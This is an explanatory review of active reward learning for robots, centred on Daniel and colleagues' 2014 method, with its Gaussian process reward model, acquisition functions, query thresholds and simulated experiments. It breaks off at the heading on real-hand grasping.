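# Active reward learning for robots: Daniel et al. (2014) and what became of the idea

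## Teaching robots through human judgement before 2014

Active reward learning is a method for teaching a robot a skill when nobody can write down a formula for how well the robot is doing. The robot practises, and a statistical model learns to predict how a person would rate each attempt. The robot asks for a rating only when an attempt looks worth rating and the model is still unsure what the person would say. *Active Reward Learning* (Daniel, Viering and colleagues, 2014) introduced the method and tried it on a real robot hand. *Active Reward Learning with a Novel Acquisition Function* (Daniel, Kroemer and colleagues, 2015) added a new rule for choosing which attempts to ask about. Most of the ideas behind the method were older. People had been training machines by demonstration, praise and comparison for years, and some of those machines already chose which questions to ask.

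The method belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error, guided by a numerical score. For example, a robot hand might have to learn to pick up a small, heavy box. One complete attempt, from the open hand to the lifted (or dropped) box, is called a rollout. The robot draws its attempts from a policy, which here is a probability distribution over controller settings, such as the positions of the finger joints, so each rollout is slightly different. The reward function scores how good each rollout was. After a batch of rollouts, the learning algorithm shifts the policy towards the settings that received high scores, and the robot tries again.

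Programmers normally write the reward function by hand, which tends to go wrong for grasping. If a robot has no camera and measures only the forces at its fingertips, the programmer might reward a firm total grip. A grasp that holds a box tightly but tips it over then scores as well as one that keeps it level, which is roughly what happened when the Darmstadt group tried such a formula. Engineers have devised many more sophisticated measures of grasp stability, but Daniel and colleagues point out that the resulting grasps do worse than those people teach by physically guiding the robot. Their 2015 article adds that even non-experts can indicate good grasps. The problem is to draw on people's knowledge without tiring them.

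### Demonstrations, running feedback and comparisons

In inverse reinforcement learning, a person demonstrates the task and the algorithm looks for a reward function under which the demonstration scores well. *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) describes the usual procedure. The reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the robot's speed or whether it has bumped into a pedestrian. The algorithm finds the best policy for the current weights, then changes the weights so that the demonstration scores higher than every policy found so far, and repeats. *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning* (Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis, 2011) gave the problem a Bayesian form, which yields a probability distribution over the demonstrator's preferences instead of a single guess.

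In standard inverse reinforcement learning, the person decides what to demonstrate. In 2009, Manuel Lopes, Francisco Melo and Luis Montesano combined it with active learning, in which the learner selects the data it gets. According to Daniel and colleagues, the resulting learner could decide when and where to request a demonstration. Active querying about rewards therefore dates back to at least 2009, although these queries were for demonstrations rather than judgements. Relying on demonstrations is a weakness because some skills are hard to demonstrate through a robot's body (the Darmstadt group's example is throwing a basketball), and the demonstrator may first have to become an expert at the task.

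Judging a task is less work than performing it. Knox and Stone (2008), in *TAMER*, tested a framework of that name by having a person watch a program play Tetris and give it positive or negative reward as it played. The program learned to predict this reward and took whichever action it expected to earn the most. By its third game it cleared more than 50 lines on average, an order of magnitude faster than the best programs that learned alone. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, also ran the Tetris experiment with trainers from outside computer science, in sessions of about fifteen minutes. TAMER learns a reward model, as the 2014 method does, but it does not request feedback, so the trainer chooses which behaviour to judge as the program runs.

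Policy shaping, which Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping*, proposed in 2013, takes a similar stream of feedback and reads it differently. The person labels actions "right" or "wrong". The algorithm does not convert the labels into reward; it treats them as evidence about which action is best. If a label is correct with probability $C$, and an action has collected $\Delta$ more "right" than "wrong" labels, the probability that the action is a good one is

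$$\frac{C^{\Delta}}{C^{\Delta}+(1-C)^{\Delta}}.$$

With $C=0.8$ and a surplus of two "right" labels, that comes to about 94 percent. Unreliable labels count for less, and nobody has to decide how many points a "right" is worth. In small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger, with a simulated teacher that labelled every action correctly, the method beat the other ways of using feedback it was tested against. In Pac-Man it scored 0.77 against 0.58 for the next best, where zero means no better than learning without a teacher. When the teacher gave feedback only half the time and was right 80 percent of the time, the method still led in Frogger but fell behind in Pac-Man, scoring 0.13 against 0.25.

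For the box, the method is limited because the learner still needs an ordinary reward function alongside the labels and has to choose among a few discrete actions. Daniel and colleagues describe the method as actively requesting its labels, which seems to overstate the learner's role. In the experiments by Griffith and colleagues, a label arrives with a fixed probability after each action, and the learner can't influence which actions get one.

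The methods most similar to the 2014 one learn from comparisons, usually with a person saying only which of two attempts is better. Some of this work involved no person. Weiwei Cheng and colleagues ranked actions in 2011, but they derived the rankings from rollouts with a known reward function, as Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli noted the following year in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*. Riad Akrour, Marc Schoenauer and Michèle Sebag did use a human judge in 2011. Their method was intended for robot swarms, where the goal concerns the whole swarm and an expert can neither write a reward for a single robot nor demonstrate its part. The robot shows one new attempt, the expert says whether it beats the best so far, and the robot updates its estimate of the expert's preferences. It then picks the next attempt by a rule of thumb that combines estimated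 quality with novelty.

APRIL, their 2012 successor, replaced the rule of thumb with a calculation. It describes each attempt $u$ by the share of time the robot spends in various sensor-and-motor states, because people judge behaviour, and a tiny change in controller settings can change behaviour completely. A set of weights $w$ turns that description into a score $\langle w,u\rangle$. Many sets of weights will fit all the answers given so far, and APRIL looks for the attempt with the highest expected utility of selection,

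$$\mathrm{EUS}(u)=\mathbb{E}_{w}\big[\max(\langle w,u\rangle,\ \langle w,u^{*}\rangle)\big],$$

where $u^{*}$ is the best attempt so far and the average runs over the weights still in play. An attempt ranks high if many of the expert's still-possible tastes would put it well above the current best. The exact average is intractable, so APRIL approximates it, with one representative set of weights for "the new attempt wins" and one for "it loses".

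APRIL matched inverse reinforcement learning after 15 comparisons on two simulated problems: driving an underpowered car up a hill and dosing a cancer drug. Inverse reinforcement learning needed only two rounds on the drug problem and seven on the car, but it started from an expert demonstration. A program stood in for the expert throughout.

Wilson and colleagues also chose their queries actively in 2012. They showed an expert pairs of short clips that start from the same situation, and tested two ways of selecting the pairs. The first draws two policies that fit the answers so far and asks the expert to compare them if they would behave differently enough. The second generates many candidate pairs and picks the one whose answer should change the learner's beliefs most. On the hill-climbing car task, 50 queries chosen by the second rule did as well as more than 500 random ones. Active choice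 barely beat random choice on two of the four tasks, which involved a swinging two-link robot and a bicycle. For the two-link robot, 25 random queries were already enough, so there was little room for improvement. An automated expert gave all the answers here too.

*Interactive Robot Education* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2013) moved to a real robot and a human judge. The researchers trained a small wheeled robot to drive up to another one, acting as the judges themselves. They modelled the judge as more likely to answer wrongly when two attempts were closer in value. In all five runs the robot reached its goal after five comparisons. In one run the judge made a real error at the third comparison, and the robot recovered one comparison later. The task was tiny, with 16 possible situations and five preset movements.

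By 2014, active queries, noise models for human judgement and on-board training all existed. The statistical method also had a precedent in a 2008 system by Eric Brochu and colleagues, which Akrour and colleagues cite. That system helped people find a visual effect they liked, using comparisons and a Gaussian process, a regression method that gives both a prediction and a measure of its uncertainty. Daniel and colleagues added the combination of numerical ratings with an explicit model of the noise in them, on a real robot with continuous controls, where each of fifteen finger joints could take any position in its range. Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues (2021) place the work in the same way in *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, listing the two 2012 papers under active query selection and using the 2015 article as their example of numerical evaluation.

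### Ratings or comparisons

Although the field was moving towards comparisons, Daniel and colleagues argue for numerical ratings because they can convey more information. A comparison has two possible answers, so it carries at most one bit. They cite George Miller's 1956 review of experiments on human judgement, which put people's capacity at 1.6 to 3.9 bits for stimuli that vary along one dimension, or about three to fifteen levels that people can reliably tell apart. Capacity was higher for richer stimuli. They also cite a 1951 experiment by Harold Hake and Wendell Garner on whether people convey more with preset categories or with a free scale. People conveyed more with the free scale, but the difference was not significant.

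Ratings can also express strong preferences. Suppose one grasp drops the box, another lifts it askew and a third lifts it level. Comparisons can rank the three, but ratings can also show that the gap between dropping and lifting is much larger than that between askew and level. A learning algorithm that weights rollouts by their reward can use this information.

Ratings compare even more favourably if one counts the rollouts a person has to watch. A fresh pair requires two rollouts and provides at most one bit, while a five-star rating requires one and could provide up to 2.3. (Comparing each new attempt with a remembered best, as APRIL does, requires only one new rollout per bit.) But these are upper limits, and Miller's figures measure how finely people can distinguish simple stimuli. They don't show that a person who rates a grasp 7 in the first minute would give the same grasp a 7 half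 an hour later.

Daniel and colleagues acknowledge that people are better at relative judgements than absolute ones, and that earlier studies had found considerable noise in human ratings, so they model the noise. Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2023) doubt that this is enough. In *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning and Optimization*, they write that the 2015 version of the method may not be feasible in many applications because people often struggle to assign reward values at all, though they concede that a comparison gives at most one bit of information. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) says only that researchers assume comparisons are easier for people, and that this is why comparisons are widely used.

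*Interactive Robot Task Learning*, by Hindemith, Bruns and colleagues, tested the assumption fairly directly in 2022. Thirty people with little experience of robots taught a humanoid called Pepper to swing a ball on a string into a cup. Half rated each rollout from one to five stars, while the other half watched two rollouts and picked the better one. The comparison group got its first hit after 19 rollouts on average, and the rating group after 36. The ball landed in the cup in 30 percent of the comparison group's rollouts and 18 percent of the rating group's. But both groups found the job about equally demanding and the robot about equally successful.

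The two groups also used different learning algorithms, so the researchers ran both algorithms again, replacing the people with cameras that measured how far the ball passed from the cup.

| Share of rollouts that landed in the cup | Human judge | Cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings algorithm | 18% | 25% |
| Comparisons algorithm | 30% | 19% |

With cameras, the ratings algorithm was significantly better. Hindemith and colleagues conclude that the people caused the difference, and the interviews suggest that this was because raters changed their standards. Many gave high marks early on for a ball that came near the rim, then reserved them for actual hits once they had seen one. The paper gives their number as ten in the text, but its tally lists only six raters as having changed strategy. Nobody in the comparison group reported a change.

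This is evidence against ratings, and it conflicts with the noise model in Daniel et al. (2014), which treats each rating as the person's true reward plus a random error that averages out to zero. If people rate more strictly as the robot improves, late attempts score lower than equally good early ones, and collecting more ratings does not remove this bias.

The experiment doesn't settle the matter, however. Replacing the cameras' exact distances with a five-star scale made the ratings algorithm's input less precise as well as less consistent, and a finer scale might have recovered some of that loss. The ratings algorithm also waited for ten ratings before each update, which the raters did not know. Neither algorithm built a reward model or chose when to ask for feedback. Ten people in the comparison group said they had made mistakes, as did nine of the raters, and some in the comparison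 group complained that the two movements looked too much alike.

More recent evidence is more favourable to ratings. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) reports a study in which eight people rated attempts at a simulated reaching task. They often gave different ratings to attempts that the task's own reward function scored about the same, yet policies trained on their ratings did only slightly worse than policies trained on simulated ratings. The study was small and had no comparison group, but it suggests that a suitable learning method can tolerate a good deal of human inconsistency.

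The one-bit argument is now somewhat weaker, because people can compare more than two attempts at once. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gave ten expert users 21 minutes with each of two tools, one for comparing pairs of attempts and one for comparing whole groups interactively. The group tool led to the better policy in seven of ten sessions and to an average reward of 1043, against 648 for the pairwise tool. Some of that gain may come from the interface rather than the grouping. Still, ranking just four attempts can provide up to 4.6 bits, more than the top of Miller's range, without requiring a numerical score.

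## The 2014 method: a reward model that decides when to ask

Daniel and colleagues train the policy and the reward model together because each depends on the other. The policy cannot improve without a reward model, and a reward model trained only on early rollouts, which are mostly bad, would have no examples of success.

### One cycle of learning

For the robot hand and the box, a cycle goes like this:

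1. The robot draws 15 sets of finger-joint positions from its policy and tries a grasp with each.
2. It reduces each rollout to an outcome, a short list of measured features. Here these are the sizes of the forces at the fingertips.
3. The reward model predicts the person's rating of each outcome, with a measure of uncertainty.
4. An acquisition function, a formula for how useful a rating would be, scores every outcome, including those from earlier cycles. The robot considers only the top scorer. It either asks about that one or asks nothing more in this cycle.
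5. If it asks, it repeats the grasp in front of the person, who gives it a number. The reward model takes in the rating and the robot returns to step 4, so a cycle can contain several queries or none.
6. The learning algorithm updates the policy from the predicted rewards of all 15 rollouts, most of which nobody has rated.

The last step reduces the number of ratings needed, because rating one grasp also provides a reward for every similar grasp. Before the first rating, the model cannot distinguish between outcomes, so the first query is effectively arbitrary.

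The paper's pseudocode updates the policy before the reward model, while its text uses the order above. The text's order makes more sense in the first cycle, because a reward model without ratings predicts the same reward for every rollout, so the policy would learn nothing from it.

Step 5 requires an extra rollout and assumes that a repeated grasp turns out like the original, because the pseudocode stores the new rating with the original outcome. If the box slips on the second try but not on the first, the rating of the second try is stored with the forces from the first, and the model can only treat the mismatch as noise in the person's judgement.

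### Why the model works on outcomes

A more direct approach would predict ratings from the controller settings, as Bayesian optimisation usually does. This family of methods searches for the maximum of a function that takes a lot of time or effort to evaluate. It fits a model to the results so far, uses an acquisition function to choose the next settings to try, and repeats. On the robot hand, it would need a rating for every rollout and would have to learn how fifteen joint positions relate to a person's opinion. The 2014 model only has to relate a few fingertip forces to that opinion.

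In the worst case, the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (Brochu, Cora and de Freitas, 2010) gives the number that guarantees a result within $\epsilon$ of the best as $(C/2\epsilon)^d$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions and $C$ limits how steeply the function can change. If $C=1$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, that is 3,125 samples in five dimensions and about 30 billion in fifteen. Practical methods need far fewer samples because they assume that the function is smooth, but they also struggle when the points are so far apart that one rating is little help in predicting another.

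More recent work suggests that part of this difficulty lay in the tuning. *Understanding High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (2025) traces some failures to the length scale, the distance over which a model expects results to be similar. If the length scale starts too short in a high-dimensional problem, the fitting procedure gets almost no signal to lengthen it and leaves it unchanged. *We Still Don't Understand High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (2025) finds that a suitably modified linear model, one of the simplest kinds of model, rivals the most sophisticated methods. Bayesian optimisation on the controller settings would therefore probably be a stronger competitor today than in 2014, but it would still need a rating for every rollout.

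Because the reward model works on outcomes, the robot can only request ratings for outcomes it has already produced. It doesn't know which joint positions would produce a given set of forces, and an arbitrary outcome might not even be physically possible. Daniel and colleagues considered learning how settings determine outcomes, but expected that to take far more rollouts.

The method also requires someone to choose the features beforehand, in this case fingertip forces. The reward model therefore predicts the same reward for two grasps with the same forces, even if one visibly tilts the box. The 2015 article mentions a partial remedy, a separate length scale for each feature, which lets the model learn from the ratings which features to ignore but can't add a feature that nobody measured.

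### Predictions with a measure of doubt

The reward model is a Gaussian process. It rests on a kernel, a formula for how strongly the rewards of two outcomes $o$ and $o'$ go together:

$$k(o,o')=\theta_0^2\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert o-o'\rVert^2}{2\theta_1^2}\right).$$

The height $\theta_0$ sets how widely rewards vary overall, and $\theta_1$ is the length scale. Outcomes much closer together than $\theta_1$ should have nearly the same reward, while those several length scales apart should have almost unrelated rewards. The variance of the noise in the person's ratings is $\beta$.

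Suppose the person has rated $n$ outcomes. Let $R$ be the column of ratings, $K$ the table of kernel values between all pairs of rated outcomes with $\beta$ added along the diagonal, and $\mathbf{k}$ the column of kernel values between the rated outcomes and a new outcome $o$. The model's prediction for $o$ then has mean and variance

$$\mu(o)=\mathbf{k}^{\top}K^{-1}R,\qquad \sigma^2(o)=k(o,o)-\mathbf{k}^{\top}K^{-1}\mathbf{k}.$$

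The mean is a weighted sum of the ratings, with more weight on outcomes similar to the one being predicted. Far from all rated outcomes, the mean falls back to zero and the deviation $\sigma$ rises to $\theta_0$. The ratings $R$ do not appear in the variance, so for fixed kernel settings the model's uncertainty depends only on where the rated outcomes lie, and a high rating reduces it as much as a low one.

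The program chooses $\theta_0$, $\theta_1$ and $\beta$ by finding the values that make the ratings so far most probable. A dozen ratings is little data for this. The noise is especially hard to estimate because the robot never asks about the same outcome twice, so it has to infer how erratic the person is from differences between the ratings of similar outcomes. In their tutorial, Brochu and colleagues describe the opposite practice of resampling the apparent best points when measurements are noisy.

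### Four ways to score an outcome

Daniel and colleagues tried four acquisition functions from the existing literature. Probability of improvement, which Harold Kushner proposed in 1964, is the chance that an outcome beats the best one so far:

$$\mathrm{PI}(o)=\Phi\left(\frac{\mu(o)-f^{*}-\xi}{\sigma(o)}\right).$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, $f^{*}$ is the value of the best rated outcome and $\xi$ is the margin by which a new outcome must exceed it. With $\xi=0$ the rule is greedy, since it prefers a probable tiny gain to a less probable large one. A larger margin makes it explore more, but the rule is very sensitive to this choice. The tutorial points out that with human ratings the margin can stand for the smallest difference a person would notice.

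Expected improvement also counts the size of the gain. With $M=(\mu(o)-f^{*}-\xi)/\sigma(o)$ and $\phi$ for the normal density, it is

$$\mathrm{EI}(o)=(\mu(o)-f^{*}-\xi)\,\Phi(M)+\sigma(o)\,\phi(M).$$

Daniel and colleagues cite a suggested margin of 0.01. Their scale ran to 1,000, so that margin is practically zero unless one rescales it.

The meaning of $f^{*}$ in both formulas is somewhat ambiguous. The 2014 paper calls it the value of the best sample in the training set, which could mean the highest rating. *Portfolio Allocation for Bayesian Optimization* (Brochu, Hoffman and de Freitas, 2010) uses the highest predicted mean among the points already tried. This is safer with a noisy judge, because one overgenerous rating would otherwise set $f^{*}$ too high for any other sample to exceed.

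The upper confidence bound is an optimistic estimate, the predicted mean plus some multiple of the deviation. Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, worked out how large the multiple should be:

$$\mathrm{UCB}(o)=\mu(o)+\sqrt{v\,\gamma_n}\;\sigma(o),\qquad \gamma_n=2\log\left(\frac{n^{d/2+2}\pi^2}{3\delta}\right).$$

They proved that, with high probability, the average shortfall from the best possible choice shrinks to zero. The proof assumes that the program can try any point, so the guarantee doesn't carry over to a robot that can ask only about outcomes it has produced. The multiple also grows with the number of samples $n$ and the number of features $d$. Daniel and colleagues list $v=1$ as the recommended value. With five features, ten ratings and $\delta=0.1$, the deviation is then multiplied by 5.3, so it is unsurprising that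 this rule asked for many ratings in the 2014 simulations. The value $v=0.2$, which Brochu, Hoffman and de Freitas used in their tests, would reduce the multiple to 2.4.

Hedge is a mixture for people who can't decide. Each acquisition function nominates an outcome, and the program picks among the nominees at random, favouring functions with a good record. If $g_j$ is the accumulated gain of function $j$ and $c$ is a positive constant, the probability of picking its nominee is

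$$p(j)=\frac{\exp(c\,g_j)}{\sum_i\exp(c\,g_i)}.$$

The original version by Brochu and colleagues adds the updated model's prediction for each function's nominee to that function's gain, whether or not the function was picked. The 2014 paper updates only the gain of the function it picked. When predicted rewards are positive, an early pick therefore makes the same function more likely to be picked again, because the other gains don't change. Brochu and colleagues also describe Exp3, a variant for cases where only the chosen option's reward is visible. It counteracts this tendency by dividing each reward by the probability of the choice and making some picks purely at random. The 2014 formula includes neither correction.

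### When the robot stops asking

Some candidate always scores highest under each of the four functions, so the functions alone would never end the queries. Daniel and colleagues added two stopping rules, either of which ends the queries for that cycle.

The robot stops asking for ratings if the top-scoring outcome already has one, rather than moving on to the runner-up. An already rated outcome can score highest only because the candidates form a finite list. Ordinary Bayesian optimisation searches a continuous range, where a point right beside a rated one is slightly more uncertain and will usually score higher.

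It also stops if the model's uncertainty is small compared with the noise in the person's ratings. The robot asks only if

$$\frac{\sigma(o)}{\sqrt{\beta}}>\lambda,$$

where the query threshold $\lambda$ is a number that the programmer chooses. A higher threshold means fewer queries and, beyond some point, worse learning. The idea is that when the model is already more certain about an outcome than the person is consistent, another rating would mostly add noise.

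The pseudocode in both papers gives the ratio as $\sigma/\beta$, but the text gives it as $\sigma/\sqrt{\beta}$, which has consistent units. Since $\beta$ is a variance, its square root is in rating points, like $\sigma$, so the ratio stays the same whether people rate out of 100 or out of 1,000. With $\sigma/\beta$, switching from 100 to 1,000 would make every ratio ten times smaller.

The ratio has a maximum of $\theta_0/\sqrt{\beta}$, which it reaches only for outcomes unlike any that have been rated. If the programmer sets $\lambda$ above that maximum, the robot never asks for a rating. The ratio is below 1 for any outcome that already has a rating.

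This last property disappears in the 2015 article, which adds $\beta$ to the formula for $\sigma^2$. The deviation then describes the person's next rating, including noise, instead of the underlying reward, and the ratio is always above 1. The same $\lambda$ is therefore easier to exceed. A threshold of 1.3 under the 2015 formula corresponds to 0.83 under the 2014 one. The two papers report the same results for $\lambda$, so at most one of the formulas matches the program that produced them.

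### Keeping old ratings useful

A rating improves the reward model's predictions only for similar outcomes. If the policy switched to a very different style of grasp after each cycle, earlier ratings would be of little use and the robot would have to ask for new ones. Daniel and colleagues therefore pair the reward model with relative entropy policy search, an algorithm that keeps each new policy close to the last. *Relative Entropy Policy Search* (Peters, Mulling and Altun, 2010) introduced the algorithm because policy updates often lose information and settle too early on a poor solution. *Non-parametric Policy Search with Limited Information Loss* (van Hoof, Neumann and Peters, 2017) describes how this happens. A greedy update can abandon a whole region because the few attempts there were bad by chance.

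The algorithm looks for the policy with the highest expected reward, subject to a limit $\varepsilon$ on how far it may move. It measures the move by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. In a task that always starts from the same situation, the solution gives each rollout $i$ a weight

$$w_i\propto\exp\left(\frac{R(o_i)}{\eta}\right),$$

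where $R(o_i)$ is the predicted reward, and then fits the new policy to the weighted rollouts. The limit $\varepsilon$ determines $\eta$. A tight limit makes $\eta$ large and the weights nearly equal, so the policy barely moves. With a loose one the best few rollouts take nearly all the weight. In Daniel (2016), in *Learning Hierarchical Policies from Human Ratings*, the author's doctoral thesis, a two-dimensional toy problem illustrates both failures: the cautious policy takes too long to arrive, and the greedy one stops exploring before it has found the best solution.

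Small policy steps make old ratings likely to stay relevant but don't guarantee it, because the limit applies to controller settings and the ratings apply to outcomes. A slight change in a finger's position may make it miss the box, which changes the forces completely.

### A worked example

Suppose the outcome has a single feature, the kernel has height 100 and length scale 1, and the person's ratings have noise with a standard deviation of 20, so $\beta=400$. The person has given one outcome a rating of 80. The robot has produced three unrated outcomes, at distances of 0.1, 0.5 and 2 from the rated one.

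For the outcome at distance 0.5, the kernel value is $10{,}000\times e^{-0.125}\approx 8{,}825$. The table $K$ has a single entry, $10{,}000+400=10{,}400$. The predicted mean is $8{,}825/10{,}400\times 80\approx 67.9$, and the variance is $10{,}000-8{,}825^2/10{,}400\approx 2{,}510$, which gives a standard deviation of 50.1. The other rows follow the same way. The acquisition functions use $f^{*}=80$ and $\xi=0$, and the upper confidence bound adds twice the standard deviation to the mean.

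| Distance from rated outcome | Mean $\mu$ | Deviation $\sigma$ | $\sigma/\sqrt{\beta}$ | Probability of improvement | Expected improvement | Upper confidence bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (already rated) | 76.9 | 19.6 | 0.98 | **43.77%** | 6.4 | 116 |
| 0.1 | 76.5 | 21.9 | 1.1 | 43.73% | 7.1 | 120 |
| 0.5 | 67.9 | 50.1 | 2.5 | 40.4% | **14.5** | 168 |
| 2 | 10.4 | 99.1 | 5.0 | 24.1% | 14.1 | **209** |

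Each of the three functions selects a different outcome. The upper confidence bound is highest for the farthest outcome, whose ratio of 5.0 is well above a threshold of, say, 3, so the robot asks about it. Expected improvement is highest, by a small margin, for the outcome at distance 0.5, so the robot would ask with a threshold of 1.5 but not with 3. Probability of improvement is slightly higher for the rated outcome than for any other, and the robot asks nothing, whatever the threshold. Using the predicted mean of 76.9 for $f^{*}$ instead of the rating of 80 would not change that.

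So the robot asks for a rating only when it is uncertain about an outcome and the outcome also seems promising. Under probability of improvement, an outcome can seem unpromising simply because nobody has rated anything like it. Suppose the farthest outcome was in fact an excellent grasp, which the person would have rated 200. That rating would have raised the model's prediction for it from 10 to 193. Without the rating, the grasp is treated as a poor one in the policy update. With $\eta=50$, it receives about 9 percent of the total weight of the four rollouts, compared with 25 percent under equal weights, and the robot becomes less likely to try anything similar again.

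The result reverses if the person rated the first outcome at −80 instead. The deviations stay the same, but the farthest outcome, with a predicted mean of −10.4, now has a 76 percent chance of being an improvement, against 56 percent for the rated one. Under probability of improvement, the robot therefore chooses the farthest outcome and asks for a rating. This means that a robot that has seen only failures asks about anything new, and a single success can be enough to stop its questions. The position of zero on the rating scale matters because the model predicts zero for anything unfamiliar. On a scale from 0 to 100, it predicts the worst possible rating for every unfamiliar grasp, unless the programmer first subtracts a typical rating from every rating.

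## The 2014 experiments in simulation and on a robot hand

Daniel and colleagues presented the method at the Robotics: Science and Systems conference in Berkeley in July 2014. They had tested it on simulated reaching, simulated movements through set points, and grasping with a real robot hand. They ran most of the comparisons in simulation, where they could replace the human rater with a program and repeat each run.

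### The simulated arm

The simulated arm moves in a plane and has five links, each with a rotary joint. Its task is to bring its tip to a target. Each joint follows a dynamic movement primitive, a common method for generating smooth movements. It works like a damped spring that pulls the joint towards its final position, with an added push that varies over time. The push is a weighted sum of 20 fixed curves, and the policy chooses the weights, so the five joints have 100 controller settings in total.

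The true reward depends only on how far the tip $p_r$ ends up from the target $p_g$:

$$R=1000-100\,\lVert p_r-p_g\rVert.$$

A miss of one unit of distance lowers the reward by 100 points. The programmed rater returned this reward plus random noise with a standard deviation of 20, equivalent to misjudging the distance by 0.2 units. Daniel and colleagues made the problem harder by describing each outcome through the five joints instead of the position of the tip. The reward model therefore had to learn from the ratings both where the target is and how the joints determine the tip's position. They ran each setting ten times.

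Of the four acquisition functions, the upper confidence bound required the most ratings and probability of improvement the fewest. Probability of improvement also ended with the lowest reward, but the differences in final reward were small. The group used it for the later comparisons and for the robot hand. Ordinary policy search, without a reward model, needed a rating for each of about 800 rollouts, while the paper's graph of queries for the four functions stops at 150.

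The query threshold λ had a larger effect. Learning was stable up to λ = 1.3. Raising it to 1.5 halved the number of queries but moderately reduced the reward. According to the text, performance began to degrade at 2, although the published curves cover only 1.1, 1.3, 1.5 and 5. When the group changed λ by an order of magnitude, the robot failed to learn the task.

It is a little surprising that such a small increase in λ, from 1.3 to 1.5, halves the queries. If the reward model estimated the noise correctly at 20 points, the increase raises the uncertainty above which the robot asks from 26 points to 30 under the 2014 formula, or by 15 percent. Under the 2015 formula, which counts the rater's noise as part of the uncertainty, that threshold rises from about 17 points to 22, or by a third. The 2015 formula fits the result somewhat better, but that doesn't prove which formula the program used.

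Daniel and colleagues call tuning the threshold λ straightforward. It is in simulation, where a program can supply as many ratings as needed. Someone teaching a real robot a new task can't easily try four thresholds, because each trial run requires more human ratings, which the threshold is meant to reduce.

The group also tested the rule that ends a cycle's queries when the top-scoring outcome already has a rating. With this rule, the robot reached an equally good final reward and asked for considerably fewer ratings. In the five-link experiments, the robot could ask only about rollouts from the latest cycle, a restriction that the 2015 article mentions but the 2014 paper does not. This prevents questions about attempts from earlier versions of the policy, so it may account for some of the low query counts.

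To check the programmed rater, the group replaced it with a person, who gave ratings on a vertical bar on a screen. The reward and the number of queries developed in much the same way. This makes the simulated results more credible, but only for tasks like this one, where the person judges a single distance and everyone would agree on which attempt came closer. Someone rating a grasp, by contrast, has to decide how much a crooked grip matters compared with a weak one. The group published the learning curves without reporting how noisy the person's ratings were, so the check doesn't show whether 20 points of noise was realistic or whether the person's standards shifted during a run.

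### Two rival methods

The first comparison was with Bayesian optimisation applied directly to the 100 controller settings. Both methods used probability of improvement as the acquisition function. Bayesian optimisation found no good solution within 50 ratings, and the active method was significantly better after that.

This comparison is based on the number of ratings, not rollouts. After 50 ratings, Bayesian optimisation has data from only 50 movements. With the active method, the robot made several hundred rollouts for a few dozen ratings in the other five-link experiments, and it probably did so here too. Comparing by ratings makes sense if the person's time is the main constraint, but if the robot's time or wear matters more, the active method's advantage could be much smaller. The active method also used the joint features, which Bayesian optimisation did not, so the result doesn't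 show how much of the gain came from modelling outcomes and how much from the additional practice.

The second baseline was maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a 2008 method by Brian Ziebart and colleagues that can learn from imperfect demonstrations. In this comparison, the arm's movement had to pass through one or two set points, called via points, and the policy had 20 settings. The demonstrations passed within 0.1 units of the via points. Daniel and colleagues counted each rating or demonstration as one interaction and reported the best policy each method had reached after 5, 10 and 20 interactions. The figures are means and standard deviations.

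| Task and method | 5 interactions | 10 interactions | 20 interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One via point, active reward learning | 995.2 ± 2.5 | 999.2 ± 0.3 | 999.2 ± 0.3 |
| One via point, inverse reinforcement learning | 983 ± 3.3 | 977.3 ± 6.3 | 984 ± 3.0 |
| Two via points, active reward learning | 970.7 ± 13.1 | 998 ± 1.1 | 999.1 ± 0.2 |
| Two via points, inverse reinforcement learning | 994.1 ± 1.9 | 996 ± 0.5 | 996 ± 0.6 |

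Inverse reinforcement learning does better than the active method only with two via points and five interactions, by 994.1 to 970.7. This is probably because every demonstration shows roughly where both points are, while the active method has to locate them from five ratings alone. With ten interactions, the active method is slightly ahead.

With one via point, inverse reinforcement learning does no better after 20 demonstrations than after five. If these tasks used the same scale as the reaching task, a miss of 0.1 units lowers the score by 10 points, so the demonstrations would have scored at least 990. In that case, inverse reinforcement learning did worse than the demonstrations it learned from, probably not because it had too few of them. Daniel and colleagues conclude only that their own method is competitive and needs no demonstrations, which seems fair.

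A rating and a demonstration require different amounts of effort from a person, even if each is counted as one interaction. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, compared twelve people who answered comparison queries with twelve others who had corrected a robot arm by moving it by hand. On a standard workload questionnaire, physical demand averaged 3.8 for the queries and 31.7 for the demonstrations. Overall workload averaged 17.4 and 24.2, but this difference was not significant. The queries asked for comparisons rather than ratings, but both involve similar work in watching and judging.

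Demonstrations aren't always demanding, however. In *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans* (2021), Koppol, Admoni and Simmons reported on 144 people who taught a program either to land a simulated spacecraft or to caption images. Demonstrations and thumbs-up or thumbs-down labels were both among the least demanding ways of teaching. To demonstrate a spacecraft landing, people steered with a few keys. Ratings should therefore save the most effort when a person would otherwise have to push a heavy arm around or pose fifteen finger joints. For a simulated arm, the saving depends on how the person would have given the demonstration, which the table doesn't show.

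The group also replaced relative entropy policy search with a Bayesian policy gradient method, which estimates the direction in which to change the policy and how uncertain that estimate is. Both algorithms learned to pass through one via point, and the graph shows at most 12 queries for 1,000 rollouts. The reward model can therefore work with more than one learning algorithm. But the second algorithm follows the natural gradient, which, like relative entropy policy search, takes account of how much a step changes the policy. The experiment therefore gives little evidence about whether old ratings would remain useful with an algorithm that makes large changes to the policy in one step.

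### Grasping with a real hand

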